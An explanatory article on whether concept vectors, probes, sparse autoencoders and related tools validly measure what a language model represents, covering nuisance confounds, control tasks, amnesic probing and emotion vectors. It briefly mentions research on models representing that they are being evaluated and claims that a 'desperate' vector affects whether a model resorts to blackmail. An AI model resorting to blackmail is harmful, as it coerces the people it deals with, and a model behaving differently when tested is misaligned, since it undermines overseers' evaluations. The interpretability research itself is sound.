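# Do concept vectors measure what a language model is thinking about?

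## What a concept vector is and what its reading might mean

A concept vector is a list of numbers that researchers extract from a language model to stand for one concept, such as "aquariums" or "desperate". As the model processes text, it produces other lists of the same length, and researchers can compare each of them with the concept vector. A close match counts as a high reading. Researchers use these readings to track what a model represents but doesn't say, and they often describe a high reading for "aquariums" as the model "thinking about" aquariums. The reading could also be high because the word appeared a few lines earlier, because the model is preparing to say it, or because the vector stands for something slightly different from its label.

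### Tokens, layers and directions

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes by predicting one token after another. The text passes through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96), and at each layer the model holds one list of numbers for every token, called an activation. An activation has hundreds of numbers in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

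*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as reading a running list of numbers at a token position, computing something from it and adding the result back. It calls this list the residual stream. At any depth, the residual stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything earlier layers have added. Components called attention heads read from the residual stream of one token and write to that of a later one, so the activation over the word "clock" can carry information about aquariums from three lines up. After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, to give every token in the vocabulary a score for coming next.

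A single number in the residual stream need not mean anything by itself, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the model's matrices to match, and get a model that behaves identically. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are fixed mixtures of the numbers, much as north-east is a fixed mixture of north and east.

The linear representation hypothesis holds that concepts correspond to directions. It owes much to word embeddings, lists of numbers that stand for words, in which taking "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" lands near "queen". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) state the general idea that each feature of the input has its own direction, and that an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by the feature's strength. They expect networks to work this way because most of a network's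 computation is multiplying and adding. A neuron that matches a template fires more strongly the better the match, so the template is already a direction. A neuron in the next layer can also pick out a feature in one step only if the feature lies along a direction. Directions may help with learning too, since what a network learns about one can carry over to inputs unlike those in training.

These arguments make the hypothesis plausible but don't settle it for any given concept. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, that all features are directions, from a weak one, that some are. One counterexample to the strong version is that some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is so loose that hardly anything could refute it. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linear representation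 is definite only once a researcher has specified the model, the place in the model, the definition of the feature and the data. The same applies to a vector for "aquariums", which comes from one layer of one model under one kind of prompt and may not have the same meaning elsewhere.

### Extracting a vector for one word

One simple recipe, which later work has reused, comes from Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study at the AI company Anthropic. Lindsey needed vectors for, among other things, an experiment that told models to think about one word while writing an unrelated sentence. For "aquariums" the steps are these:

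1. Give the model the request "Tell me about aquariums" and stop just before its answer begins. The last token at that point is the colon after the label that opens the model's turn.
2. Record the activation over that colon at one chosen layer.
3. Do the same for 100 other words, among them "desks", "honey", "courage" and "glaciers", and average the activations.
4. Subtract the average from the activation for aquariums. The remainder is the concept vector for aquariums at that layer.
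5. Later, while the model writes something else, record its activation over each token at the same layer and take the cosine with the vector.

The colon is a convenient place to look because the model must predict the first token of its answer from there, so information about the request must already be present. The subtraction removes what the prompts have in common, such as the fact that someone has asked for information and that an answer is about to start. It leaves whatever is distinctive about the aquarium prompt, which should include the concept. But with only one prompt for the word, it will also leave anything else peculiar to that prompt.

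Other methods compare two kinds of text. Lindsey also made an "all caps" vector by subtracting the activations on a control prompt from those on a prompt in capitals. For a broad concept such as desperation, a researcher can average the activations over many texts that express it and subtract the average over texts that do not.

A cosine has no natural threshold above which a concept counts as present, so Lindsey compared the cosine for the target word with those for a set of unrelated words on the same tokens. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* justifies the recipe itself by its effect on the model's responses, which the word influences when the vector is added strongly enough. That supports using the vector to write a concept into a model. Using the same vector to read a concept out requires a further assumption, which can fail because of the geometry discussed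 below.

### Projection and cosine

Suppose each activation has only three numbers. The activation at the colon is (6, 4, 3) for aquariums, and the average for the other words is (4, 3, 1). The concept vector *v* is the difference, (2, 1, 2), and its length is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3.

To compare a later activation *h* with *v*, multiply the two lists number by number and add up the products, which gives the dot product *h · v*. The two usual readings divide it by different things:

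$$\text{projection} = \frac{h \cdot v}{|v|} \qquad\qquad \text{cosine} = \frac{h \cdot v}{|h|\,|v|}$$

| Later activation | Length | Dot product with (2, 1, 2) | Projection | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 3) | 5.1 | 15 | 5 | 0.98 |
| (8, 2, 6) | 10.2 | 30 | 10 | 0.98 |
| (10, 11, −2) | 15 | 27 | 9 | 0.60 |

The projection measures how far the activation extends along the vector. Doubling the activation from (4, 1, 3) to (8, 2, 6) doubles the projection. The cosine ignores length and measures only how closely the two directions agree, from −1 for opposite through 0 for perpendicular to 1 for identical. The activation (10, 11, −2) has a larger projection onto the aquarium vector than (4, 1, 3) but a smaller cosine, because much of it has nothing to do with aquariums. A falling cosine may therefore mean that the concept has faded or that other content has been added.

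Both readings also depend on a convention about distance. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that a model's training does not fix the geometry of its final representations. In the toy example, halving the third number of every last-layer activation and doubling the matching numbers in the unembedding leaves every token's probability unchanged. But the concept vector becomes (2, 1, 1) and the activation changes from (10, 11, −2) to (10, 11, −1), which raises their cosine from 0.60 to 0.82. The recipe above uses the ordinary cosine. Park and colleagues propose a different way of measuring angles, which makes concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently, such as a text's language and the sex of the person it describes.

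### Other instruments

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations from labelled texts. A linear probe learns a weight for each number in the activation, and its score is the weighted sum plus a constant. These weights also define a direction. Training adjusts them to best separate the positive texts from the negative ones, so the direction depends on the labels. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) treats both probes and differences of averages as ways of turning an activation into a single score.

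A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rebuild activations from a large stock of components, called latents, using only a few at a time. Each latent has one direction used to detect it and another used to add it to the reconstruction, and the reading is how strongly the latent is active. Training requires no labels or list of concepts. Afterwards, a person or another model interprets each latent by looking at the texts that activate it most and giving it a label.

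*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the latents with prose. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both starting as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation and writes a description of it, and the reconstructor predicts the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original. It does not directly reward true statements, and the descriptions can contain false details about the input text.

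The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, starts from what an activation does to the model's output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, another Anthropic study, defines it for each layer ℓ by an average:

$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{prompts},\; s \le u}{\text{average}} \;\; \frac{\partial h^{(L)}_{u}}{\partial h^{(\ell)}_{s}}$$

The *h* in the denominator is the activation at layer ℓ over token *s*, and the *h* in the numerator is the activation at the last layer, *L*, over token *u*, where *u* is *s* or a later token. The fraction is a Jacobian, a table that records how much each number in the last-layer activation would change in response to a small change in each number in the earlier activation. The average runs over token positions and over a thousand prompts that resemble training text. Multiplying the unembedding by this averaged table gives one direction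 for each token in the vocabulary. Moving an activation slightly along the direction for "fish" raises the model's score for outputting "fish", at that token or a later one, on average across contexts.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* averages over many prompts to isolate the model's general readiness to output a word. In a single prompt, an activation's effect on the output mixes this readiness with how the model is using the concept there. After averaging, a researcher can rank the whole vocabulary for a given activation, or compute the activation's score or cosine with one token's direction, as with a concept vector. The basic method provides no direction for words that the vocabulary splits into several tokens.

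The vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has numbers, so the J-lens vectors overlap, and there are usually many ways to write the same activation as a weighted sum of them. The study therefore defines the J-space as the set of activations that a small number of J-lens vectors, typically no more than 25, can produce when added together with weights of zero or more. An activation's J-space component is the nearest point in this set, and the rest of the activation lies outside the J-space.

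### What it would take for a reading to be valid

Nobody can directly observe whether a model is thinking about aquariums. Social scientists call such a property a construct, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) stresses that a construct is separate from researchers' measurements of it. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the intended property. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) notes that the concept comes from psychological testing, where personality can't be observed directly either.

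Convergent evidence shows that a score agrees with other measures of the same construct, for example if the aquarium reading rises on the tokens where an NLA's description mentions fish tanks. Discriminant evidence concerns what a score should not measure. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) examines whether measurements vary in ways that suggest they capture another construct. Klein gives a stricter form that suits concept vectors. A nuisance is a property that is distinct from the target concept but may occur together with it. The score may well correlate with the nuisance in ordinary text, because the concept does too, but it should not change when the nuisance changes and the concept stays fixed.

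### Four explanations of a high reading

Suppose a prompt mentions aquariums, the model then copies a sentence about an old clock, and the aquarium vector's reading is high at the word "clock".

The phrase "thinking about" suggests that the model holds the concept or uses it. A model holds a concept if its activation contains the concept in a form that does not depend on the exact words of the prompt, and it uses the concept if later computation draws on it. An activation can contain information that no later layer uses, and it would be odd to call that thinking. Anyone who says the model is thinking about aquariums presumably means at least that something later in the computation would be different without the concept.

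A high reading could instead come from lexical priming. In the instruction experiment, the prompt contains the word "aquariums", and Lindsey suggests that some attention heads probably attend to earlier tokens fairly indiscriminately and so carry a representation of the word to every later position. Words such as "fish", "glass" and "tank" might raise the reading in the same way, even if the concept's own word never appears. Priming is the hardest alternative to separate from holding the concept, because mentioning a word to a model may be one way of making it hold the concept. The dispute is then over whether the reading tracks anything beyond the mention.

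A high reading might instead mean that the model is preparing to say the word, either as the next token or in a later sentence. This is plausible because the researcher records the vector when the model is about to talk about aquariums. Subtracting the average over other words removes the general state of being about to answer, but not the specific state of being about to say "aquariums". J-lens vectors reflect readiness to say a word by definition, since they are directions that make the word more likely. Whether this readiness amounts to thinking about the word depends on what else the same representation does.

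The reading may also be an artefact of how the researcher made the vector or of the geometry of the activation space. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that a direction derived from a limited set of contrasting texts can capture other factors that occur alongside the concept. If the texts for "desperate" are mostly in the first person, the vector will partly represent first-person writing.

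Geometry adds its own trouble, even with perfect data. Elhage and colleagues in *Toy Models of Superposition* argue that a network can store more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost, but not exactly, perpendicular. The price is interference: when one feature is active, others look slightly active. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write this out. Let *z* with the subscript *j* be the strength of feature *j* in the text, *a* with the same subscript the direction along which the model stores it, and *b* with the subscript *i* the direction a researcher uses to read feature *i*. The reading is then

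$$\hat z_i = \sum_j z_j \,(b_i \cdot a_j)$$

Every feature whose stored direction is not perpendicular to the reading direction contributes to the total. In the toy example, suppose the model stores "glass" along (2, 2, −1). An activation that carries only "glass" then has a cosine of 4/9, or about 0.44, with the aquarium vector (2, 1, 2). Real models have far more dimensions, so individual overlaps are usually much smaller, but many more features contribute.

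The formula also distinguishes the direction along which a model stores a concept from the direction used to read it, which the extraction recipe treats as the same. Suppose the model stores aquariums along (2, 1, 2). Reading along (10, 1, 22) instead gives exactly zero for glass and still responds to aquariums. Garg and colleagues show that an accurate reading depends on the reading direction being nearly perpendicular to the stored directions of other features. The right vector to add to a model can therefore give poor readings.

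The explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when a researcher changes the situation. Here, removing a vector (ablation) means subtracting from each activation the part that lies along the vector. For example, removing (2, 1, 2) from the activation (4, 1, 3) leaves roughly (0.67, −0.67, −0.33), which is perpendicular to (2, 1, 2).

| Explanation | The word is absent from the prompt | The word cannot come next | The researcher removes the vector |
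|---|---|---|---|
| The model holds or uses the concept | High if the text or task calls for the concept | Still high | If the model uses the concept, results that depend on it change, even when the word never appears in the output |
| Lexical priming | Low, unless associated words remain | Still high if the word or its associates came earlier | Little change in the task |
| Output planning | High only where the model is preparing the word | Low if the plan is for the next token; still high if it is for later | The model says the word less often; other behaviour stays much the same |
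| Artefact | Follows the accidental property, whatever the concept does | No particular change | No effect, or an effect on something unrelated to the concept |

No single column is conclusive on its own. Deleting the word from a prompt leaves related words in place, and blocking it as the next token doesn't remove a plan to use it two sentences later. A model that represents a concept may also be more likely to say its word, so a single reading can reflect both. Removing a concept vector is hard to interpret because of interference. For example, removing the aquarium vector from the activation that carries only glass, (2, 2, −1), changes it to about (1.11, 1.56, −1.89). Since the activation didn't represent aquariums, any change in the model's behaviour would come from damage to its representation of glass.

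## Why an accurate reading can measure the wrong thing

The usual evidence for a concept vector is its accuracy, meaning that its readings are high for texts that express the concept and low for texts that don't. But a vector can separate the two groups perfectly even if part of it represents something other than the concept.

### A vector with a nuisance mixed in

Suppose a researcher extracts a vector for "desperate" from two groups of texts. Of the desperate texts, 90% are in the first person, compared with 10% of the others. Let *T* be 1 for a desperate text and 0 for any other, and let *N* be 1 for a first-person text and 0 for any other. Suppose the model stores desperation along a direction *u* and first-person writing along a direction *v*. Both have length 1 and they are perpendicular, so a text's activation is *h* = *Tu* + *Nv*. The average activation is *u* + 0.9*v* for the desperate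 texts and 0.1*v* for the others. The concept vector *w* is the difference:

$$w = (u + 0.9\,v) - 0.1\,v = u + 0.8\,v$$

The dot product of an activation with this vector is then

$$h \cdot w = T + 0.8\,N$$

Dividing by the length of *w*, about 1.28, would give the projection, but it wouldn't change the order of the texts.

| Text | *T* | *N* | Dot product with *w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desperate, first person | 1 | 1 | 1.8 |
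| Desperate, third person | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Calm, first person | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Calm, third person | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every desperate text scores at least 1 and every calm text at most 0.8. Researchers often summarise accuracy by the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one; guessing gives 0.5. Here the AUROC is 1, the same as for *u* alone. But rewriting a calm third-person text in the first person raises its score by 0.8, four fifths of the effect of making it desperate. Klein gives the same argument for any nuisance weight between 0 and 1.

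The AUROC barely falls even when the nuisance outweighs the concept. If the model stores first-person writing twice as strongly, as 2*v*, the score becomes *T* + 3.2*N*, and calm first-person texts outscore desperate third-person ones. Both kinds are rare in these data, so only 1% of comparisons between a desperate and a calm text pair one with the other, and the AUROC is still 0.99. A score that measured only first-person writing would have an AUROC of 0.90, counting ties as half.

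The weight of 0.8 is the difference between the nuisance's rates in the two groups, 0.9 and 0.1. Lindsey's recipe for "aquariums" uses a single prompt for the word, so anything in that prompt and in none of the comparison prompts, including the word itself, has a rate difference of 1. The concept never occurs without its word in those data, so they can't show which of the two the vector stands for. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, note that no method can separate two completely correlated concepts without extra assumptions, but that a few examples in which one concept occurs without the other can be enough in principle. A prompt about fish tanks that avoids the word "aquariums" would be one such example.

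### How much equally accurate readings differ

Klein measured the problem in two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with four pairs of target and nuisance:

| Texts | Target | Nuisance | Edits to the nuisance | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 210, by crowd workers | 41% |
| Short biographies | Surgeon or nurse | The person's gender | 1,561, by a language model | 93% |
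| Amazon reviews | Negative opinion | Negation, such as "not" or "never" | 1,427, by a language model | 58% |
| Amazon reviews | Negative opinion | First-person writing | 1,083, by a language model | 68% |

For each pair, Klein resampled the training texts so that the nuisance accompanied the target at a rate of 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. Klein then averaged each text's activations over its tokens at seven layers. Klein calls the scoring methods extractors. The 70 standard extractors for each pair were differences of averages, logistic regression probes with various settings, and partial least squares, which finds a few directions that vary together with the label. For another 35 probes, Klein first removed directions associated with the nuisance from the activations.

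The edits were meant to change only the nuisance. In the Amazon reviews, for example, "doesn't work" became "fails", and "Would recommend" became "I would recommend". Two language models then judged each pair of texts without being told which was the edit or what should have changed. Klein kept an edit only if both models judged that the target was unchanged, the edited text was no less fluent and the meaning had not changed in any other major way. Both also had to judge that the nuisance had changed, except in the Amazon reviews, where Klein used word lists to check this. Placebo edits, which swapped neutral words for synonyms, showed how much the scores move when neither the target nor the nuisance changes.

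Nuisance sensitivity is the average change in score under the accepted edits, divided by the gap between the average scores for target and non-target texts. The gap is measured on texts where the target and nuisance are unrelated. A sensitivity of 0 means the edits cause no net shift, and 1 means they move the score as far as changing the target would. In the toy example, it is 0.8.

Klein counted two extractors as equally accurate if a 90% confidence interval put their AUROCs within 0.01 of each other. With the nuisance at a rate of 0.9, the extractors that matched the best one looked like this:

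| Target and nuisance | Best AUROC (Qwen, Gemma) | Nuisance sensitivity in Qwen | Nuisance sensitivity in Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service and food | 0.966, 0.979 | 0.54 to 0.83 | 0.25 to 0.63 |
| Occupation and gender | 0.998, 0.998 | 0.09 to 0.42 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| Negative opinion and negation | 0.992, 0.994 | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Negative opinion and first person | 0.993, 0.994 | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.06 to 0.25 |

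In Qwen, rewriting only what a review says about the food moved the "service" score at least halfway to the opposite verdict. On the biographies, 65 of Qwen's 70 standard extractors were as accurate as the best, but some were more than four times as sensitive to gender as others. A rate of 0.9 is realistic for the biographies, where 85% of the surgeons are men and 91% of the nurses are women. Placebo edits had a median effect of 0.01 to 0.06.

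On the restaurant reviews, every extractor within 0.01 of the best AUROC responded roughly fully to edits of the service opinion (0.84 to 1.19), but sensitivity to food ranged from −0.10 to 0.89 across models and training rates. Checking only that a score responds to its target, service, would not have exposed this difference in sensitivity to food.

Choosing the most accurate extractor doesn't reliably help either. Among extractors within 0.05 of the best AUROC, the rank correlation between accuracy and nuisance sensitivity ranged from −0.61 for Gemma on restaurant reviews to +0.38 for Gemma on biographies. It was negative or about zero in six of the eight combinations of model and setting, so more accurate extractors were often somewhat less sensitive to the nuisance. The positive correlations occurred only on the biographies, where nearly every extractor is close to perfect and accuracy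 barely differs between them.

In the two Amazon settings, the correlation in the extraction data was enough to put first-person writing into the score. First-person writing is about equally common in ordinary negative and positive reviews (66% and 68%), while negation appears in 64% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones. If probes picked up a nuisance feature because the model already associates it with the target, they should have been more sensitive to negation. Klein found the reverse at a training rate of 0.9. Among the more accurate extractors, median sensitivity was 0.12 to 0.17 for first-person writing and 0.05 to 0.06 for negation. A "desperate" vector extracted from mostly first-person texts could therefore partly measure first-person writing.

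At a training rate of 0.5, where target and nuisance are unrelated, the net shift stayed within 0.08 of zero for the biographies and both Amazon settings, but it still reached 0.28 for the restaurant reviews in Qwen. Individual reviews also shifted in opposite directions, by a median of 0.25, and these shifts partly canceled out in the average.

Part of the remainder is interference. If *u* and *v* overlap, even a vector exactly along *u* gives a score of *T* + (*u* · *v*)*N*. On the restaurant reviews, the service and food directions had cosines of 0.65 to 0.83, and Klein could predict the food sensitivity of differences of averages from this overlap to within 0.11 on average. The overlap affected logistic probes much less. Balanced extraction data are therefore useful, but they don't guarantee a vector that responds to only one concept when the model stores two concepts along similar directions.

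### Choosing a cleaner extractor

A researcher who has labels for the nuisance can choose a better extractor without writing any edits. Klein tested extractors on the development texts where the target and nuisance depart from their usual pairing, such as biographies of female surgeons and male nurses, and picked the one with the highest AUROC. In Qwen, this reduced sensitivity to the nuisance from 0.69 to 0.54 for food, from 0.22 to 0.13 for gender and from 0.17 to 0.11 for first-person writing, with an average loss of ordinary AUROC of at most 0.012. When the pool also included the probes with the nuisance removed, the three figures fell to 0.34, 0.03 and 0.07, with an average loss of at most 0.007. However, a high AUROC on these texts doesn't prove that a score measures the target, because a score that measured only the absence of the nuisance would also get a perfect AUROC.

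Accuracy fell more for a fifth pair, which Klein reports in an appendix because the judges rejected most of the edits. The target was toxicity in online comments and the nuisance was a mention of Muslims or LGBTQ people. With a training rate of 0.9, the most accurate toxicity scores usually ranked harmless comments that mention these groups above toxic comments that don't. Selecting on the disagreeing texts from the full pool cut Qwen's sensitivity from 0.43 to 0.15 but also lowered the AUROC by 0.034. Accuracy falls because the nuisance helps to predict the target in data with the same correlation, so a researcher who optimises accuracy has a reason to keep it.

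The edits are the weakest part of the study. Agreement between the two judges was only poor to moderate, and only the restaurant reviews had human labels to check them against. In those reviews, 94% of the accepted edits were correct, but the judges also rejected half of the good ones. Two other language models read a sample of accepted negation edits and rated 12% and 22% of them as broken or as changing the opinion, its strength or a fact. Flawed edits affect the size of the effects more than the comparison between extractors, whose ranking hardly depended on which edits Klein kept. Klein also repeated the test in Qwen with the activation over the last token, which is closer to how researchers use concept vectors. Gender sensitivity among the near-best extractors then ranged from 0.10 to 0.74.

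Klein's results concern what a score tracks in a text and don't establish how the model uses the direction behind that score. A service score that follows comments about food might come from a direction that the model uses for its general impression of a restaurant, or from one that no later layer uses. The edits can't distinguish these cases because they change the input text and don't directly alter the model's activations.

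### Control tasks and amnesic probing

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, also worried that a probe might learn a task by itself instead of revealing what the model represents. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising words. They called the difference between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control task "selectivity".

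A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two were almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the network could have achieved most of its accuracy by memorising.

Control tasks are still used, but they have drawn objections. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a study of prompts as probes, control accuracy dropped sharply when a randomly initialised model replaced the trained one, so control accuracy depends on the model's representations as well as on the probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the target property. That inference is too strong when a nuisance is present, because random labels break the connection with both the nuisance and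 the target. The score *T* + 0.8*N* would therefore pass the control test.

To test whether a probe relies on a suspected nuisance, a control has to keep that nuisance intact. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict success from activations at successive positions in a model's written reasoning. Success rates differ by position, so a probe might do well by detecting position alone. For its controls, the paper shuffles labels only among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. The real probes beat these controls by an average AUROC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, which rules out position as the whole explanation.

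In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether BERT, a model that predicts words from their context, uses the properties a probe detects in it. They trained a linear classifier to detect a property, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated these steps until no linear classifier could do noticeably better than guessing the most common answer. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words.

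When Elazar and colleagues removed detailed part-of-speech information from BERT, its word-prediction accuracy fell from 94% to 12%, whereas removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 56%. Removing information about where phrases begin left accuracy at 94%, although a probe had detected phrase beginnings with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal. The result for phrases depends partly on the set-up. When they hid the words BERT had to predict, as in its training, removing information about phrase beginnings lowered accuracy by just under one percentage point.

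But amnesic probing uses classifiers to find the property, and these can also pick up a nuisance feature. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving the removed labels back to the model and retraining its last step, which restored most of the lost accuracy for part of speech but not for grammatical dependencies. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved that classifiers that place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples can use a nuisance feature even when the concept alone would allow perfect classification. If the nuisance agrees with the concept on those examples, using it as well widens the gap between them and the boundary. Removing the resulting direction then also damages information about the nuisance, so a fall in performance no longer shows that the model was using the concept.

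In the toy example, such a classifier would use *u* alone if the training data contained all four kinds of text. Without the calm first-person and desperate third-person texts, it would give *u* and *v* equal weight. A few counterexamples would improve a difference of averages much less, because each counts as only one text among many.

### Directions that follow their examples

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, showed how much a probe can rely on correlated features in ResNet50, a network that classifies images. They trained an ordinary probe for horses, collected images without a horse that the probe had wrongly accepted, and trained a new probe with those images labelled as horses. They repeated this for 148 kinds of object. Although the new probes were trained without any correctly labelled examples of their object, they detected it with 74% accuracy, compared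 with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The average cosine between the directions of the two probes was 0.62. Some of this similarity is expected because the ordinary probe selected the images, and the network might represent a false positive as similar to a horse in more than its background. In a separate test that supports the role of backgrounds, replacing them with random ones reduced the accuracy of ordinary probes from 83% to 55%, and that of differences of averages from 80% to 54%.

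Mueller and colleagues got a more favourable result for language models. They generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and varied how strongly two of these properties were correlated in the training data. The probes' scores tracked their targets about equally well at correlations up to 0.5, and less well above that. But a score can track its target closely even when it is contaminated. At a rate of 0.7 (a correlation of 0.4), the toy score is *T* + 0.4*N*, and it still has a correlation of 0.93 with *T* on texts where *T* and *N* are unrelated. On the restaurant reviews, Klein found that Qwen's near-best extractors had nuisance sensitivities between 0.15 and 0.54 at that rate. Mueller and colleagues also found that steering with sparse autoencoder latents that looked specific to one concept often changed several concepts.

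There may also be no unique direction to find. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) compared two ways of locating gender in BERT's representations of biographies, logistic regression and LEACE, a method designed to remove a concept so that no linear classifier can recover it. Each found a small set of directions that predicted gender as well as the full activation did. But a new classifier could still recover much of the gender information after the logistic regression directions were removed, and almost none after the LEACE directions were. The two sets were therefore different, and a conclusion about how gender relates to profession in one might not hold in the other.

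Two recent proposals try to separate the target from the nuisance. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) reverses the usual probe by predicting activations from several known features at once. In the toy example, fitting activations to *T* and *N* together recovers *u* and *v* separately, provided the two properties don't always vary together and the researcher has labelled *N*. *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) deals with document embeddings, which social scientists use to measure properties such as novelty. It suggests rewriting each text to remove the target property and subtracting the new score from the old one. For a desperate first-person text, this gives 1.8 − 0.8 = 1, the contribution of desperation alone. But the method works only if the rewriting leaves the nuisance in place, so it needs the same careful edits as Klein's test.

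In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) examined differences of averages that researchers use to measure evaluation awareness, a model's representation of being tested. Noël combined six ways of announcing a test with six ways of presenting ordinary use, placed them around identical task texts, and extracted a vector from each of the 36 combinations. Vectors from the same wording but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9995, while vectors from different wordings had an average cosine of only 0.37 in ten models. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between score and size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the wording, so larger models could appear either less or more aware. Four models are few for a correlation, but the slope for a given wording was similar when Noël recomputed it on separate halves of the test items.

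Noël also adapted the control task to these vectors. Each published vector was an average of differences between paired prompts, so Noël flipped the sign of each difference at random, which keeps the construction but removes its meaning. The resulting vectors reached between 70% and 116% of the scores that Manek had published for four models. Each score is the best result over all layers, so even a meaningless vector scores well above zero. The test set also made high scores easy to reach. A classifier given only which words each prompt contained separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.993.

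## How much of a reading word associations can reproduce

Noël's word-only classifier suggests a test for any concept vector, which is to check whether a list of words can do the same job. A list of words doesn't think about evaluations, so if it can match a vector, the vector's success is weak evidence that the model is thinking about them. Emotion vectors are a demanding case for this comparison because the texts used to make them leave out the emotion's name. These vectors also support some of the strongest claims in the field, for example that a "desperate" vector affects whether a model resorts to blackmail.

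### Stories that never name the emotion

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for 171 emotions from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, using stories the model wrote itself. It wrote 12 short stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, 205,200 in all. The researchers told it not to use the emotion's word or direct synonyms, and to convey the feeling through behaviour, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and circumstances. In one "desperate" story, a man whose rent cheque has bounced refreshes his bank balance every hour and takes his games console to a pawn shop.

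They recorded activations about two thirds of the way through the model and averaged them over each story from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then averaged over all the stories for one emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions. To reduce unrelated fluctuations, they also gave the model emotionally neutral dialogues and found the main directions along which those activations varied, enough of them to account for half the variance. If *d* is the difference of averages for an emotion and the *u*'s are the neutral directions, the emotion vector is

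$$v = d - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (u_i \cdot d)\, u_i$$

The vectors did well on several checks. In a large collection of other documents, they read highest on passages that illustrated the matching emotion. Multiplying the "desperate" vector by the unembedding showed that it raised the scores of "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt". Sofroniew and colleagues also wrote twelve user messages that imply an emotion without naming it, such as one about a daughter's first steps and another about an eviction notice after 18 months without work. The matching vectors had high cosine similarity with the model's activations at the colon before its answer. The "loving" vector responded to all twelve, probably because the model was about to answer sympathetically.

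The direction along which the vectors differed most ran roughly from unpleasant to pleasant emotions (valence), and another ran from calm to intense ones (arousal). The vectors' positions along these directions correlated with human ratings of valence and arousal at 0.81 and 0.66, respectively. Sofroniew and colleagues were not surprised by this, and expected that a simple embedding of the stories, or even of the emotion words, might show something similar.

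In all these checks, texts for different emotions also use different words. The eviction message contains "unemployed", "savings" and "gone", and the message about first steps contains "precious".

### The same test with averaged word vectors

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, measured how far the words alone can get. A static word embedding gives each word a fixed vector, learned from which words occur near it in a large body of text. "Sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" as in "a sharp suit". Barenholtz used three well-known sets of such vectors, GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText, and represented each text by the average of its words' vectors. If *x* with the subscript *i* is the vector of the *i*-th of *n* words, the text's dot product with a concept vector *v* is

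$$\bar{x} \cdot v = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i \cdot v$$

Each word therefore adds the same amount to the total wherever it stands and whatever surrounds it.

Because Sofroniew and colleagues did not release their stories, Barenholtz used a public collection that a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had written from the same prompt for twelve emotions. The collection's filter had removed 493 of 1,300 texts, nearly all for naming an emotion, which left 709 stories and 98 neutral dialogues. Barenholtz built emotion directions with the original method and tested them on stories about topics not used to build them. A second set of directions used no stories. The direction for "desperate", for example, was the static vector for that word minus the average of the static vectors for the other eleven emotion words.

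| Direction built from | AUROC | Stories matched to the right emotion out of twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.84 to 0.88 | 41% to 51% |
| The emotion words alone | 0.75 to 0.80 | 28% to 33% |
| Guessing | 0.50 | 8% |

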